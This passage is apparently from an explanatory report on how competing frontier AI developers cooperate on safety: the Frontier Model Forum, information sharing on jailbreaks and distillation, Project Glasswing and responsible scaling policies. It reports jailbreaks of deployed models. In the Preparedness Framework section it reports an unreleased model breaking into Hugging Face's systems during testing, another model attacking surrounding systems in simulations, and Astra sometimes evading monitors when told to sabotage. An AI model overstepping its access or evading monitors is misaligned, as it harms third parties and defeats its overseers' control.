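# Where Competing AI Developers Can Agree on Safety

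## What counts as a safety agreement between competing AI developers?

In a safety agreement between AI developers, companies competing to build the most capable AI systems accept a shared duty or restraint to reduce the risk of serious harm. They are most concerned about AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems escaping their operators' control. A few of these agreements are signed contracts, but most are looser, and some are hard to distinguish from ordinary company announcements.

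The parties are mostly frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft also build models, and rent computing power to some of the others. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean digest of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, describes a three-way race at the front of the field between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

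AI developers are competing for large sums of money. According to the same digest, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The companies also bid against each other for staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one researcher away from Apple.

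### The Frontier Model Forum

These rivals work together on safety mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on July 26, 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set out four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge about risks with governments and others, and support for socially useful applications such as early cancer detection. The Forum's *Our mission* page now omits the last aim and lists only best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

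Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on May 20, 2024, according to its *Updates* page. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, appeared before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Membership is therefore already a mild safety agreement, because it requires competing companies to have the same kind of policy.

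A company must also be near enough to the frontier. The founders' first definition covered models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, excluded every existing model. The current definition requires a general-purpose model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer somewhat less than a year behind the leader can still qualify.

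On the day the Forum was announced, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". There are grounds for suspicion, since the members fund the Forum, their representatives sit on its operating board, and it has the tax status that American law gives to business associations. But the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, declined to argue for particular measures even when speaking to Congress. Each member remains free to lobby on its own. The small scale of the joint effort is perhaps a better reason for doubt. Meserole put the Forum's funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million since its founding, roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic together took in per hour at their late-summer rate.

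### Five forms of cooperation

The Forum is one way of cooperating among several, and they differ in how much they bind.

Under parallel policy, the least binding arrangement, each company decides on its own to adopt similar conduct and owes the others nothing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither company promised the other anything, so either could change its mind without breaking its word to a rival.

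Similar opinions are an even weaker form of agreement, and it seems best not to count them, because a shared view of what governments should do doesn't change how the companies behave. For example, within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* judged remarkably alike.

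In a joint statement, companies sign the same text. Eight companies signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published on December 2, which supports the US government's advice to move quickly to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The statement is two sentences long and has no deadline or task for any particular company, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

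A government can also broker and witness a pledge between companies. The heads of six companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, making a voluntary commitment on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

Companies that sign a contract with each other take on mutual obligations. The nearest example is the March 2025 agreement in which members of the Frontier Model Forum undertook to share information about threats to frontier models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes it as the first of its kind. "Contract" may be too strong a word, though. Meserole calls it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", and Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so an outsider cannot tell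 whether a member that kept a discovery to itself would be in breach.

A shared institution goes furthest, at least on paper, because the companies hand some decisions to a body with its own rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that in September 2026 the three companies were planning such a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They are modeling it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Forum is also a shared institution, but its mandates are to study, advise and pass on information, not to police its members.

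This order ranks the forms of agreement and is little guide to any particular text. A precise policy that one company adopts alone, with outside assessors on site, may restrain that company more than a vague document with six signatories.

### Why a firm may cut safety work that it wants everyone to do

The standard account of why even companies that care about safety need agreements comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI. Careful development takes money and time, because a company has to test its systems, study their likely effects, sometimes delay a release and sometimes drop a lucrative product. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to take such care. Askell and colleagues argue that this pressure is weaker in AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, so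 they will not pay extra for a safer one. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, in the same way that a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver.

Competition also gives companies a reason to be less careful. The first company to reach a new capability can win customers who later find it troublesome to switch, and can secure chips, data and researchers while they are still available. A company that would gladly spend three more months on testing if its rivals did the same has reason to hesitate if they will use those months to overtake it. If every company reasons this way, they all end up testing less than they wanted to. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each sees a gain in not cooperating.

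The argument assumes that being first brings a significant advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. If it brings little, the pressure mostly disappears, and in many markets latecomers have done better than pioneers because they could copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as though they cared only about profit. They don't believe this but use it to examine a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

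Still, people inside the race describe it in much the same terms. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In his plan, Anthropic could invite evaluators in on its own, but the companies must agree on limits to the rate of AI progress, partly with government help. He has a stake in the matter, but he is well placed to know his own company's incentives.

### Two games

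Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two versions of the problem. Suppose firms A and B have agreed on a safety measure, and each now decides whether to keep or break the agreement without seeing the other's decision. The numbers below show how good each result is for each firm, with A's number first. They are invented, and only their relative sizes affect the firms' choices.

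The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police tempt two suspects to inform on each other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

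The other is the assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma.

| Assurance game | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A breaks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, if B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. Each firm therefore wants to keep the agreement if it expects the other to, and breaks it only if it fears the other will. There are two stable outcomes, a good one where both keep the agreement and a bad one where both break it, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. How confident a firm needs to be before it keeps the agreement depends on the payoffs. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is certain its rival will keep the agreement still does better by breaking it.

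Most game-theoretic work on competition between AI developers concerns states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be a trust dilemma. They reason that an AI strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control of it, so breaking an agreement to hold back would be a bad choice even for the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that the strategic situation in its model depends on how far apart the rivals are in capability and how likely a catastrophe is. Under some conditions, both sides choose to pause. Under others, both would prefer a common pause but fear that the rival will exploit it. Under still others, racing is the only stable outcome, even though both expect it to end badly.

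The argument applies only partly to companies. Katzke and Futerman assume players who put survival first. A company that breaks an agreement gets the sales, while strangers may bear most of the damage, which moves its payoffs back towards the prisoner's dilemma. But companies do bear some of the damage. By the time of the White House meeting in September 2026, NDTV Profit reported, the whole industry was under scrutiny because AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms. When one company's accident harms all of them, the assurance game is the better model. Probably neither game fits the whole industry, and the same two companies may well be in one game over sharing news of an attack and in the other over delaying a product.

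### Three questions to ask of any agreement

Safety agreements differ in how much each signatory gives up by complying. In the tables, a firm whose partner complies gives up whatever it could have gained by breaking the agreement. That amount is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and negative in the assurance game, where breaking the agreement would leave the firm worse off. The statement on encryption requires so little that signing it is hardly any evidence of a company's willingness to make a sacrifice. Signatories to the same agreement can also give up different amounts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. That does not make the call insincere, but a slowdown that preserves the companies' ranking affects the leader differently from the company in fourth place.

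It matters who can check a safety agreement, because a firm that will keep its word only if others do needs some evidence that they are doing so. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The White House Accord provides for external auditors but leaves open who will choose them and what standards they will apply.

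A penalty for breaches can make an agreement worth keeping. Suppose that breaking the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma brought a penalty of 3. A lone breaker would end up with 2, less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement, and two breakers would end up with minus 2 each. Keeping the agreement would then be the better choice whatever the other firm did. Weaker checking calls for a larger penalty. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to double to deter as well on average. The Accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, so a signatory that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

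## What information about attacks do they share?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum tell each other about flaws in AI models and about people who try to exploit those flaws. Their voluntary agreement of March 2025, which the Forum spent about a year preparing with the companies' experts and lawyers, also covers dangerous things the models can do, though members may not share this information in practice. The Forum reports that the arrangement works, but outsiders have little evidence to check this.

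### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. The standard example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes an early jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", a block of text that ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

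Threats are the attackers and their methods. A company might share a cyber-threat indicator, a trace such as a network address or a pattern of sign-ups that other companies can use to recognize the same attacker.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as running a cyberattack without human help or designing a biological weapon. Sharing information in this category is commercially sensitive because it may reveal to rivals what a company's own product can do.

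Only members of the Frontier Model Forum take part in the information sharing. Before they signed the agreement, the Forum tested the process with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its products, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It has since built what it calls legal and technical architecture for confidential exchange, meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the aim is to connect teams that build particular defenses without sending them large amounts of general news.

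The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, and the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. A company may use a rival's report to detect attackers, test its models, repair its own systems or create training examples that close a known safety gap, but not to improve its model's skill in a subject such as chemistry.

Some laws still require companies to report serious incidents to governments, and the Frontier Model Forum plays no part in those reports. The Forum wants near misses and other early warnings to go through voluntary channels. It also argues that companies would share less if telling each other about a problem triggered a legal duty to report it. This is probably true, though the argument also suits companies that would rather not report.

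The agreement's text is not public, so outsiders don't know what happens to a member that breaks these rules. If there is no penalty, a member's only incentive to follow them is the risk that other members will share less information with it.

### What members have shared

The fullest public account of results is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. It reports that members have shared information such as security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" (collections of prompts that get past safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biology and computer security questions that could serve good or bad ends, and to compile such questions for testing. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to concrete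 improvements at member companies.

The Forum doesn't disclose how many reports have passed through the channel, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or what the recipients changed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) urged the companies to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. The public evidence supports the claim that members exchange useful material, but it doesn't show whether the channel is busy or nearly idle.

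Better use of the channel would still not reach companies outside the Forum, such as xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The Forum announced in February 2026 that it intended to test sharing with frontier companies that are not members, and in May it still described this as future work.

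Outside researchers find many of the flaws, but may tell only one of the affected companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay researchers for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether these researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. If they can't, that company depends on the first to pass on the warning. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks, however, allows researchers to tell other affected developers.

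### Joint action against distillation

The best-documented use of the channel is sharing information about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Someone copying a model this way opens many accounts, asks the model large numbers of questions and trains a new model to produce similar answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are the most useful for this, so developers usually hide the full reasoning from users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes ways to get round this, such as asking the model to grade another model's work and explain its marks in detail. These methods all have innocent uses too, which makes copying hard to detect.

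In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It called for coordinated action by the industry and governments. The Frontier Model Forum published its own paper on the subject the same day, according to its *Publications* page.

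Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. A longer version of the story in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, said that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating despite well-known tensions between their chief executives.

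AI companies have reason to pool what they know about attacks because each can observe only its own customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a September report in which Anthropic accused MiniMax of using an undisclosed shell company to sell access to only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Two companies that compare payment details and network addresses are more likely to notice such a customer than either is alone.

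Cooperation did not stop the copying. In the same September report, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, more than it had attributed to all three companies in February. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own and kept the exchanges as training data. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and Anthropic reported disrupting the schemes it found. But blocking accounts does not stop companies that obtain Claude's outputs without one. Anthropic also alleged that another Chinese company, SenseTime, had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged such purchases much harder to prevent than direct attacks.

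### Safety or commercial defense?

The companies present distillation as a safety problem. A copy trained on a model's answers can gain its skill at coding or chemistry without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Most Chinese developers then release their models for anyone to download, so no company can watch for misuse or cut off a criminal. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure American infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

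The mechanism is plausible, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Anthropic says copied models are "unlikely" to keep the safeguards, but that depends on their makers, who could add their own. Meserole cites the use of DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks. However, he takes other examples of criminal use from threat reports by Google and Anthropic, whose own products attackers have misused, so safeguards don't guarantee that a model won't be misused. It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory on September 8, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure its role in China's AI industry as a whole.

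The evidence for a commercial motive is more direct. Cheap imitations could take customers from American companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and US officials have estimated the loss at billions of dollars in profit a year, according to the Hindustan Times version of Bloomberg's story. The story also reports that AI laboratories let outside developers distill their models to build products that don't compete with them. If missing safeguards were the main objection, permission would depend on whether the copy was safe, not on whether it competed.

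Chinese critics regard the safety argument as a pretext. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times that Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, had accused American companies of trying to "kick away the ladder". He argued that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is hardly neutral, given what Anthropic later alleged about SenseTime, but he is right that the technique is common. As the Fudan University commentary observed, Anthropic's February announcement also used the accusations to support American limits on chip exports to China. Those limits would hold back the same competitors, which gives Anthropic another interest in the matter.

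This sharing is probably best described as commercial defense with some safety benefit. Three rivals cooperated quickly against an outsider who was costing all of them money. Because the commercial and safety motives didn't conflict, this is weak evidence that they would cooperate when safety costs them money.

The safety argument does help companies justify sharing information about distillation, though. The agreement's threats category covers unauthorized access to models, which fits distillation through fraudulent accounts reasonably well, but the Forum says the whole arrangement is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety. Companies that used the agreement only to protect their sales would have a weaker case, perhaps legally as well. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and said guidance on distillation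 would be especially valuable.

### Protecting model weights

Distillation is a way to copy a model without breaking into its developer's systems. A thief who did break in would try to steal the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which contain everything it can do. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without any restrictions.

Public cooperation on protecting model weights consists mostly of shared advice. The Forum published a paper on basic security practices in July 2024. Its position, as Meserole summarizes it, is that new AI capabilities do not require new kinds of security. The Forum advises companies to restrict access, hire people to try to break in, monitor their systems continuously and avoid relying on any single barrier. The agreement's threats category is broad enough to cover an attempted theft of weights, but the Forum's published examples of information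 members have shared don't include one.

The Coalition for Secure AI, which the standards organization OASIS Open launched in July 2024, also produces guidance on building and running AI systems securely. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were among its founding sponsors. Such guidance is useful to smaller companies and requires very little of the companies that write it.

### Repairing software together

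Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic went beyond advice and shared a model. In April 2026 it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave it to organizations that maintain important software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the launch partners, which included three competitors in AI (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) as well as Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

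Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By June roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organizations. Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck, and much of that work remained to be done.

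Rivals had good reasons to join the project. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run vast amounts of software, much of it built on the same free components, so a security flaw in the Linux operating system threatens all of them. The project also offered partners a combined total of up to $100 million in free use of the model. In return, they took on a weak obligation to share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able".

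Glasswing is more a program that Anthropic runs and other companies join than an agreement between equals. Anthropic chose the partners and kept control of the model. Once the free credits ran out, it charged for use, partly through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these three competitors also distributed the model. In October 2026, Anthropic moved the existing members into one tier of a permanent access program. OpenAI had started a similar program in February, and both are part of a wider pattern of restricting who may use the most capable models. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work, which would make it more like a joint institution.

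### When a partner finds the flaw

One of these partnerships went badly wrong in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with strong safeguards, and Amazon researchers found a way past them. Amazon was a Forum member, a Glasswing partner and a seller of Anthropic's models, and it reportedly told Anthropic first. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the matter with US officials, according to Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic responded by withdrawing it from everyone, and it was still unavailable two weeks later.

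Anthropic said that the jailbreak was fairly simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who agreed that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion. Officials considered the source highly credible. CNAS concluded that the severity was still disputed, and there was no agreed way to settle it.

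In July Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. The comparison with existing tools matters most. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because any scanner can.

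The Forum has since published a very similar draft and is taking comments until December 21, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum advises against relying on the draft until then. A common scale would make the sharing agreement more useful, because a company that receives a warning needs to know whether to respond immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers currently grade jailbreaks by their own, often secret, criteria, and one developer may consider a flaw critical while another considers it minor.

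### Why some information is cheap to share

A company loses very little by sharing a report about an attacker. The report describes someone else's conduct, and rivals can use it for almost nothing except defending themselves. The company does give up the small advantage of leaving a competitor exposed. But an attacker whom one company blocks may move to the next, and a serious attack through any company's model brings scrutiny on all of them. A company could also receive reports without sending any, but withholding them would gain it little, since sharing has so few drawbacks.

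Companies have more to lose from revealing their own weaknesses, as Anthropic learned in June. Written records of a risk can also help people who later sue a developer for negligence, and legal scholars have warned since 2024 that this may discourage developers from keeping them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

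Sharing details of defenses carries different risks. Anthropic has published long lists of the requests that Fable 5's filters should block, but these reveal little about how the filters work. An explanation of how they recognize disguised requests would help an attacker much more if it leaked, and it would save a rival the expense of working that out itself. Members do share some of this knowledge, as the safety protocols in the Forum's progress update show, but the Forum doesn't disclose how detailed those protocols were.

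Information about unreleased capabilities is probably the hardest to share. A company that hears a rival's next model can do something remarkable learns that the thing is possible, roughly how far behind it is, and perhaps when a competing product will arrive. The agreement's limits on use only partly protect the sender, because the recipient's researchers can't forget what they have learned, and the sender could hardly prove that its warning caused a change in the recipient's research plans.

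Glasswing is an exception. Many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, so the company was willing to show an unreleased capability to outsiders, including competitors. But Anthropic set the terms and shared the model only shortly before announcing it publicly. Partners could use the model without learning how Anthropic had built it, and Anthropic gained safer software and future customers. The Forum's channel doesn't offer a similar bargain to a company with a worrying laboratory result, and the Forum's progress update gives no example of a member using the channel to report one.

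## How much have their responsible scaling policies converged?

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published commitment to strengthen safeguards or halt if its models reach set levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Its main competitors now have similarly structured policies, and the three leading developers describe dangerous biological capabilities in very similar terms. They agree less about other risks. All three also allow themselves to take a rival's weaker safeguards into account, which weakens their promise to halt, the most burdensome of their commitments.

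### How a policy works

In the summer of 2026, a model called Astra became the first to reach the highest level of danger in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three capabilities that worry the company, which are help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A capability qualifies only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. The harm must be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or beyond repair.

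OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each capability. A model is "High" for cyberattacks if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

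OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing a version that rarely refuses requests, because real attackers may get past the refusals. It runs automated tests first, and experts may follow with slower ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

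The last step is to apply safeguards or stop. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

With Astra, OpenAI halted only some of its work. Earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI responded by pausing one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 7 it decided that Astra might be Critical and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest training run on hold until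 August 28 but continued smaller-scale work. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, initially limiting the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers.

The new safeguards were substantial. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

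So the policy probably did change what OpenAI did, at some sacrifice, although the break-in, not the threshold, prompted the first pause. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because the 2025 framework doesn't define adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra against the 2025 thresholds and decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

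### From one company's policy to a joint pledge

Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published a test version of its framework on December 18, 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024.

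Until then, each company had its own policy and was free to drop it. Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to publish a policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their strongest promise was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

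That promise is remarkable on paper, because competing companies agreed in a shared text that each might have to drop out of the race. But each signatory chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the job of deciding whether a company had crossed them. A company could comply with the text by setting a threshold so high that its models would not reach it for years.

The policies also became more similar because the companies read each other's. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a policy from Meta partly informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, along with papers from the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also encourages convergence by requiring its members to publish such a policy.

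Chinese companies have signed a looser pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 revision added misuse "in frontier fields" and gained five new signatories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a model policy closer to the Western ones, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory.

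### Did the signatories keep their word?

Not all of the Seoul signatories met the simplest test of convergence, which is publishing a policy at all. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published one.

METR also recorded what the policies contained. All 12 described who was accountable for the policy and how the company would update it. Nine said how often the company would test its models. Only eight set out conditions for halting development, and the policies from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not. Seven covered how to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, without which a company may underestimate what the model can do. The companies agreed more on administration than on provisions that could delay a product. This count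 may overstate their agreement because it doesn't measure how strict each provision is. For example, two companies may both have conditions for halting development, even if one company's conditions would almost never be met.

An older set of promises can be checked more fully. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. They agreed, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could do.

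Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies in a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies did especially poorly on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

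The study measured disclosure, so a zero here does not show that a company protected its weights badly. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defenses. But a company's competitors have much the same evidence as the researchers, so they get little reassurance when it discloses nothing, even if everyone is keeping the promise. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should volunteer evidence of how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify.

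### Where the policies agree

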